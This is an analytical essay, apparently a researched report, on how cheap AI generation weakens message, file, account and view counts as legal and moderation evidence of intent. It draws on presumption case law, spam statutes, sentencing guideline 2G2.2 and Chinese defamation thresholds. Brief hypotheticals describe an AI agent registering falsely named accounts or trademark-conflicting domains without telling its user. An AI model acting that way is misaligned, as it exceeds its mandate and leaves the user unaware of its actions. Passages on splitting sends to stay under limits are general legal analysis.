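# How cheap AI generation weakens quantity as evidence of intent in law and moderation

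## Why quantity came to stand for intent

A volume signal is a count or rate used as evidence of what someone intends or how large an activity is. It may count messages, files, accounts, court filings or grams of a drug. Courts, mail providers, banks and online platforms all rely on volume signals because they can rarely observe a person's purpose but can usually count such things. Many of their rules date from a time when each additional item took someone effort to produce. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, has removed most of that effort for anything a computer can make, so a large number of such items is weaker evidence of intent than it used to be.

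Under section 17 of Singapore's Misuse of Drugs Act, for example, if the prosecution proves that a person had more than 2 grams of diamorphine (heroin), the court must presume that the person held it for trafficking unless the accused proves another purpose. Such a rule, called a presumption, allows or requires a court to infer one fact, here the purpose, from another, here the amount. In *Mohd Halmi bin Hamid and Another v Public Prosecutor* (2005), one of the accused had collected a bag of heroin on instructions and was waiting to hear whom to give it to. The Singapore Court of Appeal upheld his trafficking conviction without using section 17, because the evidence already showed him carrying the drug for delivery. The court held that section 17 is for cases in which the prosecution has proved possession but has no act of trafficking to point to, and so relies on the amount.

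In the 1990s, Seth Breidbart devised a formula for deciding when repeated posting on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, amounted to spam. The formula takes the square root of the number of groups that received each copy of substantially the same article, then adds the roots. Two copies, one sent to 9 groups and one to 16, score 3 + 4 = 7. If the score exceeded 20 within 45 days, Usenet convention allowed anyone to cancel the articles, whatever they were about. The square root makes the formula more lenient toward one article sent to many groups at once, which was an easy beginner's mistake. A single such article had to reach more than 400 groups to exceed the limit, whereas 21 separate posts of the same text, each to one group, were enough. People who posted that way were probably running special software, so they were probably doing it deliberately.

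### From a count to a probability

How much a count proves depends on a comparison between two groups of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone looks at the evidence, that a person has the suspected intent. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence appears among people with that intent as among people without it. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which take the evidence into account.

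To apply the rule to an invented example, suppose that 1 in 100 senders on a mail service is a spammer, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that 60% of spammers send more than 1,000 messages a day, and that 0.1% of other senders do. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 0.1, or 600, and the posterior odds are 600 to 99. A sender who exceeds 1,000 messages a day therefore has about an 86% probability of being a spammer.

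If ordinary people hand their correspondence to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and 5% of ordinary people then exceed the limit too, the probability drops to about 11%. If half of the spammers who used to exceed the limit also spread their sending over several accounts, it drops to about 6%. The table gives the same figures for a service with 10,000 senders.

| Invented case | Spammers over the limit | Others over the limit | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a sender over the limit is a spammer |
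|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI agents | 60 of 100 | about 10 of 9,900 | 600 | 86% |
| 5% of ordinary senders exceed the limit | 60 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 12 | 11% |
| Half of the high-volume spammers also spread their sending | 30 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 6 | 6% |

Most of the drop in probability occurs between the first row and the second, even though the spammers' behavior is the same in both. The limit worked because ordinary people almost never reached it, so even a small increase in the number who do makes it much weaker evidence of spamming. If only 1% of ordinary senders went over, the probability that a sender over the limit is a spammer would fall to about 38%.

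An 11% chance is eleven times the 1% that the mail service started with. That may be enough to justify asking a sender to pass a further check, but it is a poor reason to close an account, and no court should convict on it. People often overestimate such evidence because they look only at how rarely an innocent person would show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a blood match that 5% of innocent people would also show. Many listeners conclude that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source. If the prior probability was 1%, the right figure is about 17%.

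Legal probabilism, the use of probability theory to analyse trials, remains a minority view among legal scholars, and Laurence Tribe attacked it as early as 1971. Philosophers and lawyers have constructed cases of "naked statistical evidence", in which guilt is highly probable but a guilty verdict still seems wrong. Counts raise the same problem, since even in the best row of the table about one flagged sender in seven is innocent, and nobody can tell from the count which one. The figures also depend on the choice of comparison group. The 0.1% might hold for private mail users but be badly wrong for shops that send a newsletter. Both objections are good reasons to ask for more than a count, but neither makes the count stronger. The argument that AI weakens it needs no exact figures, because crossing a line proves less if more innocent people cross it and no more guilty people do.

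### Four ways a count fails

The people in the second row who exceed the limit without being spammers are false alarms. Such rules have always produced some, but false alarms become common when an ordinary person can have an agent send several hundred messages overnight.

The spammers in the third row use splitting: they spread one activity over many accounts, or over many varied items, so that no single count crosses the threshold. Usenet's volunteers faced a simple version, in which a poster altered each copy slightly for each group, and they counted such copies as one article. Deciding which articles were substantially the same was the hardest part of the scheme, and it becomes harder when software can easily word every copy differently.

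In both of those failures, the person at least did what was counted. In count inflation, someone manufactures the counted items. The aim may be to look popular, as when a seller invents customers, or to make another person look guilty, as when someone buries a rival under complaints or buys the rival fake reviews that a platform will then punish. An inflated count misleads because readers assume that the items are independent of one another. The same assumption led to an error at the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died. A paediatrician put the chance of one such natural death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, then multiplied the figure by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for two. The multiplication is valid only if the deaths were unconnected, and genetic or environmental causes could easily connect them. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned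 the verdict. Similarly, two hundred complaints generated by one person are worth roughly one complaint as evidence, though they would be strong evidence if two hundred people had written them separately.

Saturation occurs when nearly every case exceeds the threshold, so exceeding it no longer distinguishes one case from another. Suppose agents become so common that 60% of spammers and 50% of everyone else send more than 1,000 messages a day. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and learning that a sender is over the threshold raises the probability that the sender is a spammer from 1% to only 1.2%.

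Moving the threshold reduces some of these failures but worsens others. A higher limit spares ordinary people who use agents, but it also lets a spammer send more from each account before opening another. A lower limit makes it more work to split messages across accounts, but it adds false alarms. Either change does little about count inflation, since whoever manufactures the items can make as many as the rule requires.

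### Why effort used to separate people

The likelihood ratio measures how well a count separates two groups, but it does not explain why the groups behaved differently. Economists have a theory of why they do. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied employers who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. He called an observable trait that people can alter a signal, and one they cannot alter, such as age, an index. Education is a signal, and so is a count of messages or reviews.

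Spence's central condition is that the signal must cost more productive applicants less than it costs others. He counted time and mental strain as costs, as well as money. If the signal costs everyone the same, applicants facing the same wages will all acquire the same amount of it, and the employer will learn nothing from it.

His numerical example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. If that level is 1.5, a less productive worker who reached it would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 paid without it, and so does not get the education. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1, and so does. Any level between 1 and 2 sorts the workers correctly.

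Suppose we extend Spence's example by making education ten times cheaper for both groups. At the old level a less productive worker now keeps 1.85, so everybody qualifies and the signal no longer separates the groups. The employer can restore the sorting by demanding a level between 10 and 20. The signal can therefore survive a general fall in cost, as long as one group still pays proportionally more than the other and the employer can keep raising the requirement. But the requirement may become absurdly high. A legislator who once took a page of careful argument as a sign of concern could hardly start asking for ten. AI also narrows the gap between the groups, because sincere and insincere correspondents can produce the same letter with the same small effort.

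Reviews, public comments and job applications fit Spence's model closely, since the people who send them want to seem sincere. Spam and drugs fit less well, because the high count is a by-product of the business and isn't meant to reveal the sender's or dealer's intent. Spence allowed for unintentional signals, but in these cases the groups differ more in how much they benefit than in how much effort they need. Writing to a thousand strangers was worth the effort for someone who made money from the replies, but for hardly anyone else. Once it takes almost no effort, a very small benefit is enough, and ordinary people start doing it too.

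### Which costs have fallen

Effort here includes several kinds of work, and AI has affected some much more than others. One is generating each additional item. Exact copies took almost no work to generate long before AI, which is why Usenet's formula was designed to detect them. Writing a thousand different texts that each made sense used to take a lot of work.

The price of that kind of work is falling very fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. A summary of the work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. A score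 of 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in cost at 5- to 10-fold a year for a given level of performance, but also finds that the most advanced models have become more expensive to run. The earlier studies it reviews vary more widely, and one found a yearly fall of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. They also find that the decline for a given level of ability slows over time, from about 75-fold a year at first to under 5-fold two years later. The slower rate is probably the relevant one for volume signals, because writing a plausible complaint or product review does not require a model that can pass a doctoral exam. The choice of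 estimate hardly matters, because even at 5-fold a year, a text that cost one cent to generate costs less than a hundredth of a cent three years later.

The other constraints come from outside the model. Delivering a message takes a stamp or a mail server that other servers will accept messages from. Opening an account may take a phone number or identity documents. Moving money takes a card or a bank account, and usually a fee. Easier text generation does little to ease any of these constraints. The hardest constraint to ease is perhaps the receiver's attention. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, February 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that older systems relied on the difficulty of writing to limit volume, and that the people receiving the resulting flood of text cannot keep up. Some receivers now use AI to do the first reading, which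 lets them get through more, but a judge or an editor who must make the final decision still has the same number of hours.

How well a count shows intent therefore depends on how much effort or money each item still requires. A hundred differently worded letters from unverified senders may have required nothing beyond generating the text, but a hundred court filings, each with a fee, still show that somebody was willing to pay a hundred fees. Software can't produce heroin, so AI generation gives no reason to doubt Singapore's 2-gram threshold, although it may give one to doubt a similar rule about digital files.

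## Legal presumptions that infer purpose from an amount

Legal rules use numbers in three ways. A number can be evidence of intent, as when a Singapore court presumes that a person with more than 2 grams of heroin meant to traffic in it. It can also be an element of the offence, one of the facts that make up the crime. Under an American law on fraudulent bulk email, a person who sends 80 sales messages in one day with a forged sender commits no offence, but one who sends 120 does. Finally, a number can measure how serious a crime is, as in sentencing tables, which courts use only after finding guilt.

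When AI makes large amounts of material easy to generate, a court that infers purpose from the amount may reach a false conclusion. If the amount is instead an element of the offense, the court infers nothing from it, so the rule stays valid, but it does less to separate serious offenders from everyone else.

### The American test

In 1965 customs inspectors at Laredo, Texas, found marijuana in psychologist Timothy Leary's car. Federal law at the time made it a crime to transport marijuana knowing that it had been imported illegally. Prosecutors did not have to prove the illegal import or Leary's knowledge of it, because jurors could infer both from possession alone unless he explained the possession to their satisfaction.

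In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the inference about knowledge. It held that a criminal presumption is unconstitutional unless the presumed fact is, with substantial assurance, "more likely than not to flow from the proved fact". This means that the presumed fact must have a probability above 50% once the other fact is proved. On the invented mail service, a presumption that every sender over the limit is a spammer would pass this test when 86% of those senders were spammers, but fail after AI agents arrived and the share fell to 11%.

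Earlier cases had suggested tests that prosecutors could meet more easily, such as whether the defendant could more conveniently produce the evidence or whether Congress could have made the proved fact a crime in itself. The Court held that meeting either test could not save an irrational inference. The Court also distinguished between inferences drawn from the same fact. In two 1965 cases, that fact was the defendant's presence at an illegal still. The Court let jurors infer that such a person was taking part in the business, since almost anyone at the site would be, but not that the person possessed the still, because people can work at a still without controlling it.

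The Court called the inquiry "highly empirical", and in *Leary* it went through congressional hearings, Bureau of Narcotics reports and books about marijuana smokers. About 79% of the marijuana federal authorities seized between 1962 and 1967 came from attempted smuggling at ports and borders, so most of the supply was probably foreign. But the Court could not conclude that most possessors knew this. It considered five ways a smoker might know: from general knowledge of the trade, from having smuggled the drug, from hearing about a supplier's source, from asking or being told at the time of purchase, and from the drug's look, packaging or taste. Mexican marijuana often crossed the border in distinctive one-kilogram bricks, for example, but wholesalers repackaged it before most smokers saw it. The Court noted that interviews with smokers would have been the best evidence, but that it had found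 none.

The justices also used information from after 1956, when Congress enacted the presumption, to see whether circumstances had changed. Annual federal seizures had grown from about 3,400 pounds to 61,400, and smoking had spread to college students and young professionals. In a footnote the Court added that a statute based on a legislature's findings can be challenged "on the ground that the facts no longer exist". Nobody had shown that most smokers knew the source in 1956 either, so *Leary* is not an example of a sound presumption that later became unsound. But its reasoning applies readily to a presumption based on volume, which is reliable only if few innocent people reach the specified amount.

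Proving such a change could be difficult. Courts give significant weight to a legislature's judgment, and a defendant would need figures on how many ordinary people now exceed the threshold. Mail providers and platforms hold most of those figures for messages and accounts.

### Turner's two packages

In June 1967 narcotics agents stopped a car in Weehawken, New Jersey, and saw one of the men in it, Turner, throw a foil package onto a wall. The package held 14.68 grams of a mixture of cocaine and sugar. Under the front seat the agents found a second package, holding 48.25 grams of a heroin mixture in 275 small glassine bags, bundled in groups of 25. Neither drug carried the tax stamps that federal law required. A jury convicted Turner on four counts, two for each drug.

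In *Turner v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both heroin convictions and reversed both cocaine convictions. The heroin bags by themselves proved that Turner was distributing the drug, because someone had packed it for individual customers, with less than a fifth of a gram in each bag. The cocaine was in one lump that was only 5% pure and contained less than three-quarters of a gram of the drug. The Court thought possessing it was consistent with personal use, even though the heroin showed that Turner was a dealer. It added that possessing heroin without the packaging would be "far short of sufficient evidence" of selling or distributing it.

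The 275 bags were strong evidence partly because filling them took work that a user would have had little reason to do. Software removes that work for anything digital. But the bags were also the right size for sale, and a similar fit between form and purpose is still good evidence when production takes no work. If someone sends 275 emails, each requesting a password from a different customer of the same bank, the time spent writing them hardly affects their value as evidence of purpose.

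The other issue in *Turner* was whether jurors could infer that the drugs had come from abroad. The same statutory wording covered heroin and cocaine, but the Court found the inference sound for heroin and did not for cocaine. Practically no heroin was made in the United States. Even if criminals had turned all the opium and morphine stolen each year into heroin, they would have produced less than 1% of the illegal supply. American companies, however, lawfully produced much more cocaine than smugglers brought in, and thieves took substantial amounts from legal stocks. If American laboratories had started making heroin on a large scale, the inference would have failed for heroin as well, even with the statute unchanged.

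### What a jury may infer and what it must

*Ulster County Court v. Allen* (1979) began when police stopped a speeding car carrying three men and a 16-year-old girl. The girl's open handbag contained two loaded handguns that were too big for it to hide. New York law treats the presence of a gun in a car as evidence that everyone in the car possesses it, and a jury convicted all four. The Supreme Court upheld the use of this presumption against the men.

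It did so by distinguishing two kinds of presumption. Jurors may accept or ignore a permissive presumption, so a court asks only whether the inference was rational on the facts of the case. The New York jury had received nearly the same instruction about a machine gun and heroin in the trunk, and it acquitted all the defendants of possessing them. The Court took this as a sign that the jurors had understood they could reject the inference. Under a mandatory presumption, jurors must draw the conclusion unless the defendant produces evidence against it, so a court asks how accurate the presumption is across cases generally. If the prosecution relies on the presumption alone, the proved fact must establish the presumed one beyond reasonable doubt.

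Leary may well have known where marijuana came from, since he was well educated and had just come from the Mexican side of the border. The presumption still failed, because the Court treated it as mandatory and most possessors would not have known. A change in what ordinary people do would threaten a mandatory presumption based on volume just as directly, but would weaken a permissive one less. A defendant who sent 5,000 messages from forged addresses gains little from the fact that thousands of honest people now send as many, because the forgery also supports the inference. An innocent defendant is still at risk if jurors rely on what a large number used to indicate.

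*Mandatory and Permissive Presumptions in Criminal Cases* (*University of Miami Law Review*, 1988) criticises the distinction as confusing and of no practical use. New York's courts avoid much of the confusion by treating every criminal presumption as permissive. *Presumptions in Criminal Proceedings Accorded the People*, a New York State Courts guide for judges, requires that the presumed fact follow with "a reasonably high degree of probability", a stricter standard than the one in *Leary*. The judge withdraws the inference from the jury if the defendant's evidence is so conclusive that no reasonable person could still draw it.

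New York has a similar presumption for drugs in cars. The commission that drafted it reasoned that a passenger would be very unlikely to overlook a large load, and that people moving "dealership quantities" do not usually take innocent friends along. Here the amount is evidence of what the passengers noticed. That reasoning doesn't apply to files. A folder with 10,000 images looks much the same on a screen as a folder with ten, and a person who shares a computer or a cloud account may never open it.

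### Singapore's 2 grams

Singapore's presumption of trafficking is mandatory and places a heavier burden on the accused than American law would allow. The accused must prove on the balance of probabilities that the drug was not for trafficking. Ho (2025), in *Revisiting the Constitutionality of Presumptions in the Misuse of Drugs Act 1973*, gives the example of a defendant who shows a 0.3 probability that the drug was for personal use. That is enough for a reasonable doubt, but the court must still convict of trafficking. In Ho's analysis, the judge is then legally required to treat the purpose as proved, whether or not the evidence justifies believing it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Carella v. California* (1989) that mandatory directions to a jury, such as that a person "shall be presumed to have embezzled" a vehicle, subvert the presumption of innocence.

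The main defence of Singapore's rule goes back to *Ong Ah Chuan* (1980), a decision of the Privy Council, then the country's highest court of appeal. Lord Diplock reasoned that the thresholds were many times a typical addict's daily dose, so it was common sense to infer that anyone transporting more was supplying others. The two quantities in the case were 100 and 600 times the threshold. An addict who used exceptionally large amounts could still rebut the presumption, and the accused knew better than anyone what the drugs were for.

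In *Jumaat bin Mohamed Sayed and others v Attorney-General* (2025), the Singapore Court of Appeal endorsed that reasoning. It rejected a challenge by four prisoners under sentence of death to the Act's related presumptions of possession and knowledge. The court held that the constitution required the proved fact to be "logically probative" of the offence, but did not require the presumed fact to be more likely than not. It agreed with the prisoners' counsel that a fact within someone's own knowledge is not necessarily easy to prove, but found the point irrelevant because the accused was still better placed than the prosecution to give an account. The American court had refused to uphold a weak inference on the basis of that kind of comparison.

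Whichever view of the burden is right, the 2-gram threshold has two advantages that a digital threshold would lack. First, there is a limit to how much heroin a person can use, but no similar limit to how many emails a business can send or how many images a hobbyist can generate and keep. Second, as Lord Diplock stressed, unauthorised possession of the drug is already a crime, so no explanation is wholly innocent, whereas most large collections of messages and files are legal.

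Ho gives an example from Singapore's Evidence Act that is closer to the digital case. A court may infer that a person who possesses stolen goods soon after a theft, and cannot account for them, is the thief. But the inference fails if a shopkeeper finds a stolen, marked dollar in the till and cannot say how it got there, because dollars pass through a shop all day. Someone whose AI agent handles thousands of messages a week is in much the same position as the shopkeeper.

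### Counting emails

Several American federal laws count things that a computer can produce, although none of those discussed here requires a court to presume intent from a number. The most detailed is 18 U.S.C. 1037, a criminal provision of the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. As FindLaw reproduces the text, a person must knowingly use one of five methods to send "multiple" commercial emails:

- breaking into a computer and sending them from it;
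- relaying them through a computer with intent to deceive people about their origin;
- materially falsifying the header, which shows where a message came from;
- registering at least five email or online accounts, or two domain names, under a materially false identity;
- falsely claiming to be the registrant of at least five internet addresses, or the registrant's legitimate successor.

Congress defined "multiple" over three periods, and set limits 25 times as high for a longer maximum sentence.

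| Period | Emails needed for the offence | Emails that raise the maximum sentence from one year to three |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 100 | more than 2,500 |
| 30 days | more than 1,000 | more than 25,000 |
| 1 year | more than 10,000 | more than 250,000 |

A program that sends one email a second passes 100 in under two minutes and 2,500 in about 42. This was already easy in 2003. In *The Criminal Spam Act of 2003* (2003), a report on a bill with closely matching text, the Senate Judiciary Committee complained that spammers sent millions of messages quickly and at very low cost. The bill targeted deception, and the committee argued that it was therefore compatible with free speech, because it restricted only sending techniques, and only for commercial email that misled people about its origin. A shop that sends 50,000 newsletters under its own name does not commit this offence,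 though it may break other rules.

The count therefore never proved much about intent, so AI does little to weaken it as evidence. Its function is to keep petty offenders out of the criminal law, and it excludes fewer of them when AI writes the messages. A sole trader who writes sales emails by hand under an invented identity might send 20 a day and stay below every limit. With an AI agent writing them, the same person could easily send 150 a day and commit a federal crime without being any more dishonest. The offence still does not cover honest senders, because they do not falsify anything.

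The statute is well designed to cover senders who split their emails across accounts or over time. Emails from any combination of the falsely registered accounts or domains count together, so a sender gains no legal advantage by using each account only briefly, although investigators still have to connect the accounts. The monthly and yearly limits cover people who spread out their emails. Someone who sends 33 emails every day stays under the daily and monthly limits but passes the yearly limit of 10,000. The highest steady rate that stays within all three limits is 27 emails a day.

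The number of accounts comes closer to being evidence of purpose. A person may use a false name on one account for privacy, but five false registrations followed by bulk advertising are harder to explain that way. The Senate committee described "account churning", in which a spammer registers many accounts under false details, often with a program, and moves from one to the next before filters catch up. An agent told only to reach more customers can now do the same. If it invents the registrants' names, the user has exceeded the count but may not have the knowledge that the offence requires. No court appears to have ruled on whether such a user "knowingly" falsifies a registration. The user's instructions and the agent's logs would probably be better evidence than the number of accounts.

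### Card numbers and domain names

Under 18 U.S.C. 1029(a)(3), it is a crime to possess fifteen or more counterfeit or unauthorised "access devices" knowingly and with intent to defraud. The term covers payment cards, account numbers, codes and other means of getting money or goods from an account. Using even one counterfeit device with intent to defraud is a separate offence under the same section, so the number fifteen matters when prosecutors can show possession but not use. Singapore's 2-gram threshold also helps prosecutors who can prove only possession, but American prosecutors must still prove the intent to defraud.

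How strongly fifteen card numbers suggest an intent to defraud depends on where they came from. Card numbers follow a public checksum formula, and a short program can list thousands that satisfy it without any AI. A programmer might legitimately keep 10,000 of them to test a payment form. A text generator cannot supply working numbers that belong to fifteen strangers, so someone usually has to steal or buy them. A jury may infer the intent to defraud from the count itself, in which case the separate intent requirement adds no protection. That inference is reasonable for the strangers' cards but very weak for the generated list. It is also unclear how the statute applies to invented numbers that open no account. Congress defined an access device as something that "can be used" to obtain value, but it included fictitious devices among the counterfeit ones. No court appears to have ruled on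 a collection of AI-generated numbers.

The law against cybersquatting, 15 U.S.C. 1125(d), lets courts use a count as evidence of intent. Under it, a trademark owner can sue someone who registers a confusingly similar domain name with a bad-faith intent to profit from the mark. In judging bad faith, a court may consider nine listed factors, among others. One is that the defendant acquired multiple domain names knowing they were identical or confusingly similar to other people's distinctive or famous marks. Congress set no minimum number, and a judge may give the factor little weight or none.

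AI makes it easier to think of domain names, but each registration still normally requires a fee. Suppose the founder of a small company asks an agent to register 30 possible names, and four resemble trademarks the founder has never heard of. Those four do not satisfy the factor, because the founder did not know about the resemblance. If all 30 are misspellings of one bank's name, the founder's knowledge is obvious from the names, and a court would hardly need to count them. The case is harder if the agent searched a trademark register, found the four conflicts and registered the names anyway without telling the founder. No court appears to have decided whether the founder "knows" what the agent found.

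## Counts that set how serious an offence is

After a conviction, a count can still affect the length of the sentence. The best-documented example is guideline 2G2.2, which American federal judges use to sentence people who possess, receive or distribute images of child sexual abuse but did not produce them. A judge starts from 18 offence levels for possession or 22 for distribution and adds more for aggravating facts, and a higher total means a longer recommended prison term. The number of images is one of those facts and adds between two and five levels. Judge Smith (2024), writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described this increase as a required step. However, the guidelines are advisory, so a judge may still impose a sentence outside the recommended range after calculating it.

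Under a note to the guideline, each video counts as 75 images. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, a probation officer attributed 3,544 images to a defendant who had only 17 ordinary image files, and the defendant challenged the 75-to-1 rule. According to Casemine, a legal database, the Eleventh Circuit treats every frame of a video as an image. This usually produces a higher count, because at 30 frames a second any clip longer than two and a half seconds has more than 75 frames.

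| Number of images | Levels added | Videos needed at 75 images each | Footage needed if each frame counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 149 | 2 | 1 | a third of a second |
| 150 to 299 | 3 | 2 | 5 seconds |
| 300 to 599 | 4 | 4 | 10 seconds |
| 600 or more | 5 | 8 | 20 seconds |

### How the top step filled up

Congress amended the guideline directly in the PROTECT Act of 2003 and meant the added levels to single out the most serious offenders. *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021), a report by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, examined 1,340 people sentenced under 2G2.2 in fiscal year 2019. The median offender had 4,265 images, about seven times the number needed for the top step, and 77.2% of offenders were on that step. Even among those convicted only of possession, the median was 2,350 images.

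Everyone in these figures is guilty, so the count cannot produce false alarms as a spam filter does. It is meant to separate more serious offenders from less serious ones, but it can now do little of that. The Commission found that 48.0% of the offenders had also engaged in other sexually abusive or exploitative conduct, either earlier or at the same time. Even if all of them were on the top step, about 56% of the remaining offenders must have been there too. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1.8, and learning that an offender is on the top step raises the probability of such conduct from 48% to at most 62%.

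Generative AI played no part in this saturation. The Commission attributed the growth in these offences largely to technology that made the images easier to get and cheaper to produce and duplicate. Storage also became cheaper and smaller, and 57.6% of offenders kept their collections on two or more devices. On a file-sharing network, downloading thousands of files may take little more effort than downloading ten. Already in fiscal year 2010, four of the guideline's six aggravating factors, worth 13 levels together, applied to the typical offender. One of the four is the use of a computer. By 2019 every offender in the study had acquired the material digitally, so that factor also no longer distinguished one offender from another.

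As more offenders qualified for the extra levels, the average low end of the recommended range rose from 98 months in 2005 to 136 months in 2019. The share of offenders whom judges sentenced within the range fell from 73.3% in 2005 to 32.7% in 2011 and 30.0% in 2019. Prosecutors sponsored sentences below the range in 22.5% of cases in 2019, up from 13.4% in 2010. These figures reflect dissatisfaction with the guideline as a whole, so they do not measure how much of that dissatisfaction is due to the image table.

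Sentences also became hard to predict. The Commission compared offenders who had the same aggravating factors and the same category of criminal history:

| Offence | Offenders with the same calculation | Shortest sentence | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | 119 | probation | 228 months |
| Receipt | 52 | 37 months | 180 months |
| Distribution | 190 | less than one month | 240 months |

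Some of that spread may be justified, since two offenders with the same calculation can differ in ways it leaves out. But the calculation was supposed to capture the main differences. When it doesn't, each judge has to decide what makes one offender worse than another, and judges disagree. The Commission also blamed charging decisions, because receiving an image carries a five-year minimum sentence and possessing one usually carries none, although the conduct behind the two charges is nearly always the same.

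### Community and conduct

In 2012 the Commission recommended that sentences depend mainly on three factors: the content of the collection and how the offender gathered it, involvement with other offenders in online communities, and abusive or exploitative conduct beyond the images. In 2019, 43.7% of offenders had taken part in such a community, and 48.0% had engaged in such conduct. Each of these two factors divides offenders into two large groups, so it can distinguish between them better than the top step of the image table can.

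Judges already appeared to take participation in a community and other abusive conduct into account. The average sentence was 71 months for offenders with neither factor, 79 months for those who had participated in a community, and 134 months for those who had engaged in other abusive conduct. Sentences fell within the guideline range in 44.3% of cases involving other abusive conduct, compared with 15.6% of cases with neither factor.

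These figures are good evidence of what judges consider serious, but weaker evidence of who is dangerous. The Commission's 2012 review found the research inconclusive on whether deeper involvement in a community was associated with a higher risk of committing other sex offences. Conduct is also harder to establish than a file count. Guideline 2G2.2 adds five levels for a pattern of abuse, but judges applied that increase to only 17.9% of distribution offenders and to smaller shares of the others. The calculation therefore left out much of the conduct the Commission identified, but almost always included the number of images.

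### Why the table has stayed the same

In 2012, the Commission asked Congress for authority to revise the parts of the guideline that Congress had dictated, but Congress had not granted it by 2021. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) scheduled amendments for 1 November 2026 that correct some wording in 2G2.2 but do not change the image table.

The same set of amendments raised the dollar thresholds for fraud, theft and several other crimes. A fraud loss now adds levels only if it exceeds $9,000, up from $6,500. The Commission explained that, because of inflation, a given loss reflects "a lower degree of harm and culpability" than it did when the thresholds were last adjusted. Similar reasoning could apply to 600 image files, at least on culpability, since acquiring them takes far less effort than it did in 2003. But the Commission could adjust the dollar amounts with the consumer price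 index, and no such index exists for files. Raising the top threshold to 4,265 files would have put half of the 2019 offenders below it, but that threshold would also become outdated as collections grew.

The Commission also deleted 26 aggravating or mitigating factors because no judge had applied them in five years. A factor that applies to nearly everybody is about as useless for telling offenders apart as one that applies to nobody, but unlike an unused factor, it does harm by lengthening almost every recommended sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) does not mention 2G2.2, although the agency plans a general evaluation of the guidelines.

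### Generated images in the count

Generative AI adds a difficulty because a person can now make hundreds of images that involve no real child. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled on the possession of such images in an opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government had charged a man with producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI-generated images and with sending such material to a minor. The court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge and left the others in place.

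Its reasoning depended on why the law bans possession. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. In 1990 it made an exception for images of real children, because banning possession protects children whom producers would otherwise exploit. In 2002 it held that this reasoning does not extend to images made without a real child. The Seventh Circuit had "some concerns" about applying these decisions to images that look just like photographs, but concluded that only the Supreme Court could change them.

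*Anderegg* is about whether possession can be a crime, and no court appears to have decided whether wholly generated images count toward the table. Suppose a defendant has 20 images of real children and 580 that were generated without using any real child. Counting only the 20 adds two levels, while counting all 600 adds five. If the count represents harm to children, the extra three levels have no basis. But the Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altered photographs of real children do affect those children's interests. A court that wanted to count only images of real children would need an investigator to sort the files, and the Seventh Circuit described generated images as virtually indistinguishable from real ones.

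### A count that other people control

Under a Chinese rule on defamation, a criminal penalty can depend on what other people do, whereas under guideline 2G2.2 the offender at least controls how many files to collect. Article 246 of China's criminal law allows up to three years in prison for defamation if "the circumstances are serious". In September 2013 the country's highest court and prosecution office issued a joint interpretation of that phrase. According to the English version in China Law & Practice's *Legislation roundup* (2013), circumstances are serious if a defamatory post has "actually been clicked or viewed" at least 5,000 times or forwarded at least 500 times. Serious harm to the victim or the victim's family also qualifies, as does a second defamation within two years of an official penalty for the first.

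Human Rights Watch's *China* (2013) called the numbers a low threshold, because users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, often reposted popular topics thousands of times. It argued that the real targets were whistleblowers and critics of the government. These criticisms apply even when every view is genuine.

The problem is worse when other people inflate the count. Suppose someone posts a false accusation against a neighbour and 300 people read it. A stranger with a grudge against the poster then writes a program that opens the page once a second. The view count passes 5,000 in less than 80 minutes, and the poster may face prison because of what the stranger did. The neighbour also has a motive to inflate the count, since the person defamed normally brings the case unless the authorities decide that the post seriously harms public order or the interests of the state.

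Faking page views doesn't require generative AI, because a very simple program can open a page. Faking 500 forwards is harder if the platform limits how often one account can forward a post, since the attacker then needs many accounts. AI can make those accounts more convincing by giving each one a history and a different comment to add to the post. But how hard it is to fake 500 forwards still depends largely on how carefully the platform checks new accounts.

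The word "actually" gives a defendant some basis for arguing that automated views should not count. To succeed, the defendant would probably need the platform's records and a reliable way to tell people from programs. Some views would still be hard to classify. If someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a discussion and the assistant opens the defamatory post, the accusation may reach that person even though no human has viewed the page.

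### Harm and culpability

A defender of these rules can reply that quantity still measures harm, even when it is weak evidence of intent. The seriousness of a crime depends partly on how much blame the offender deserves and partly on how much harm was done. A thief who takes a bag may be no more dishonest if it holds $50,000 than if it holds $500, but the owner loses a hundred times as much.

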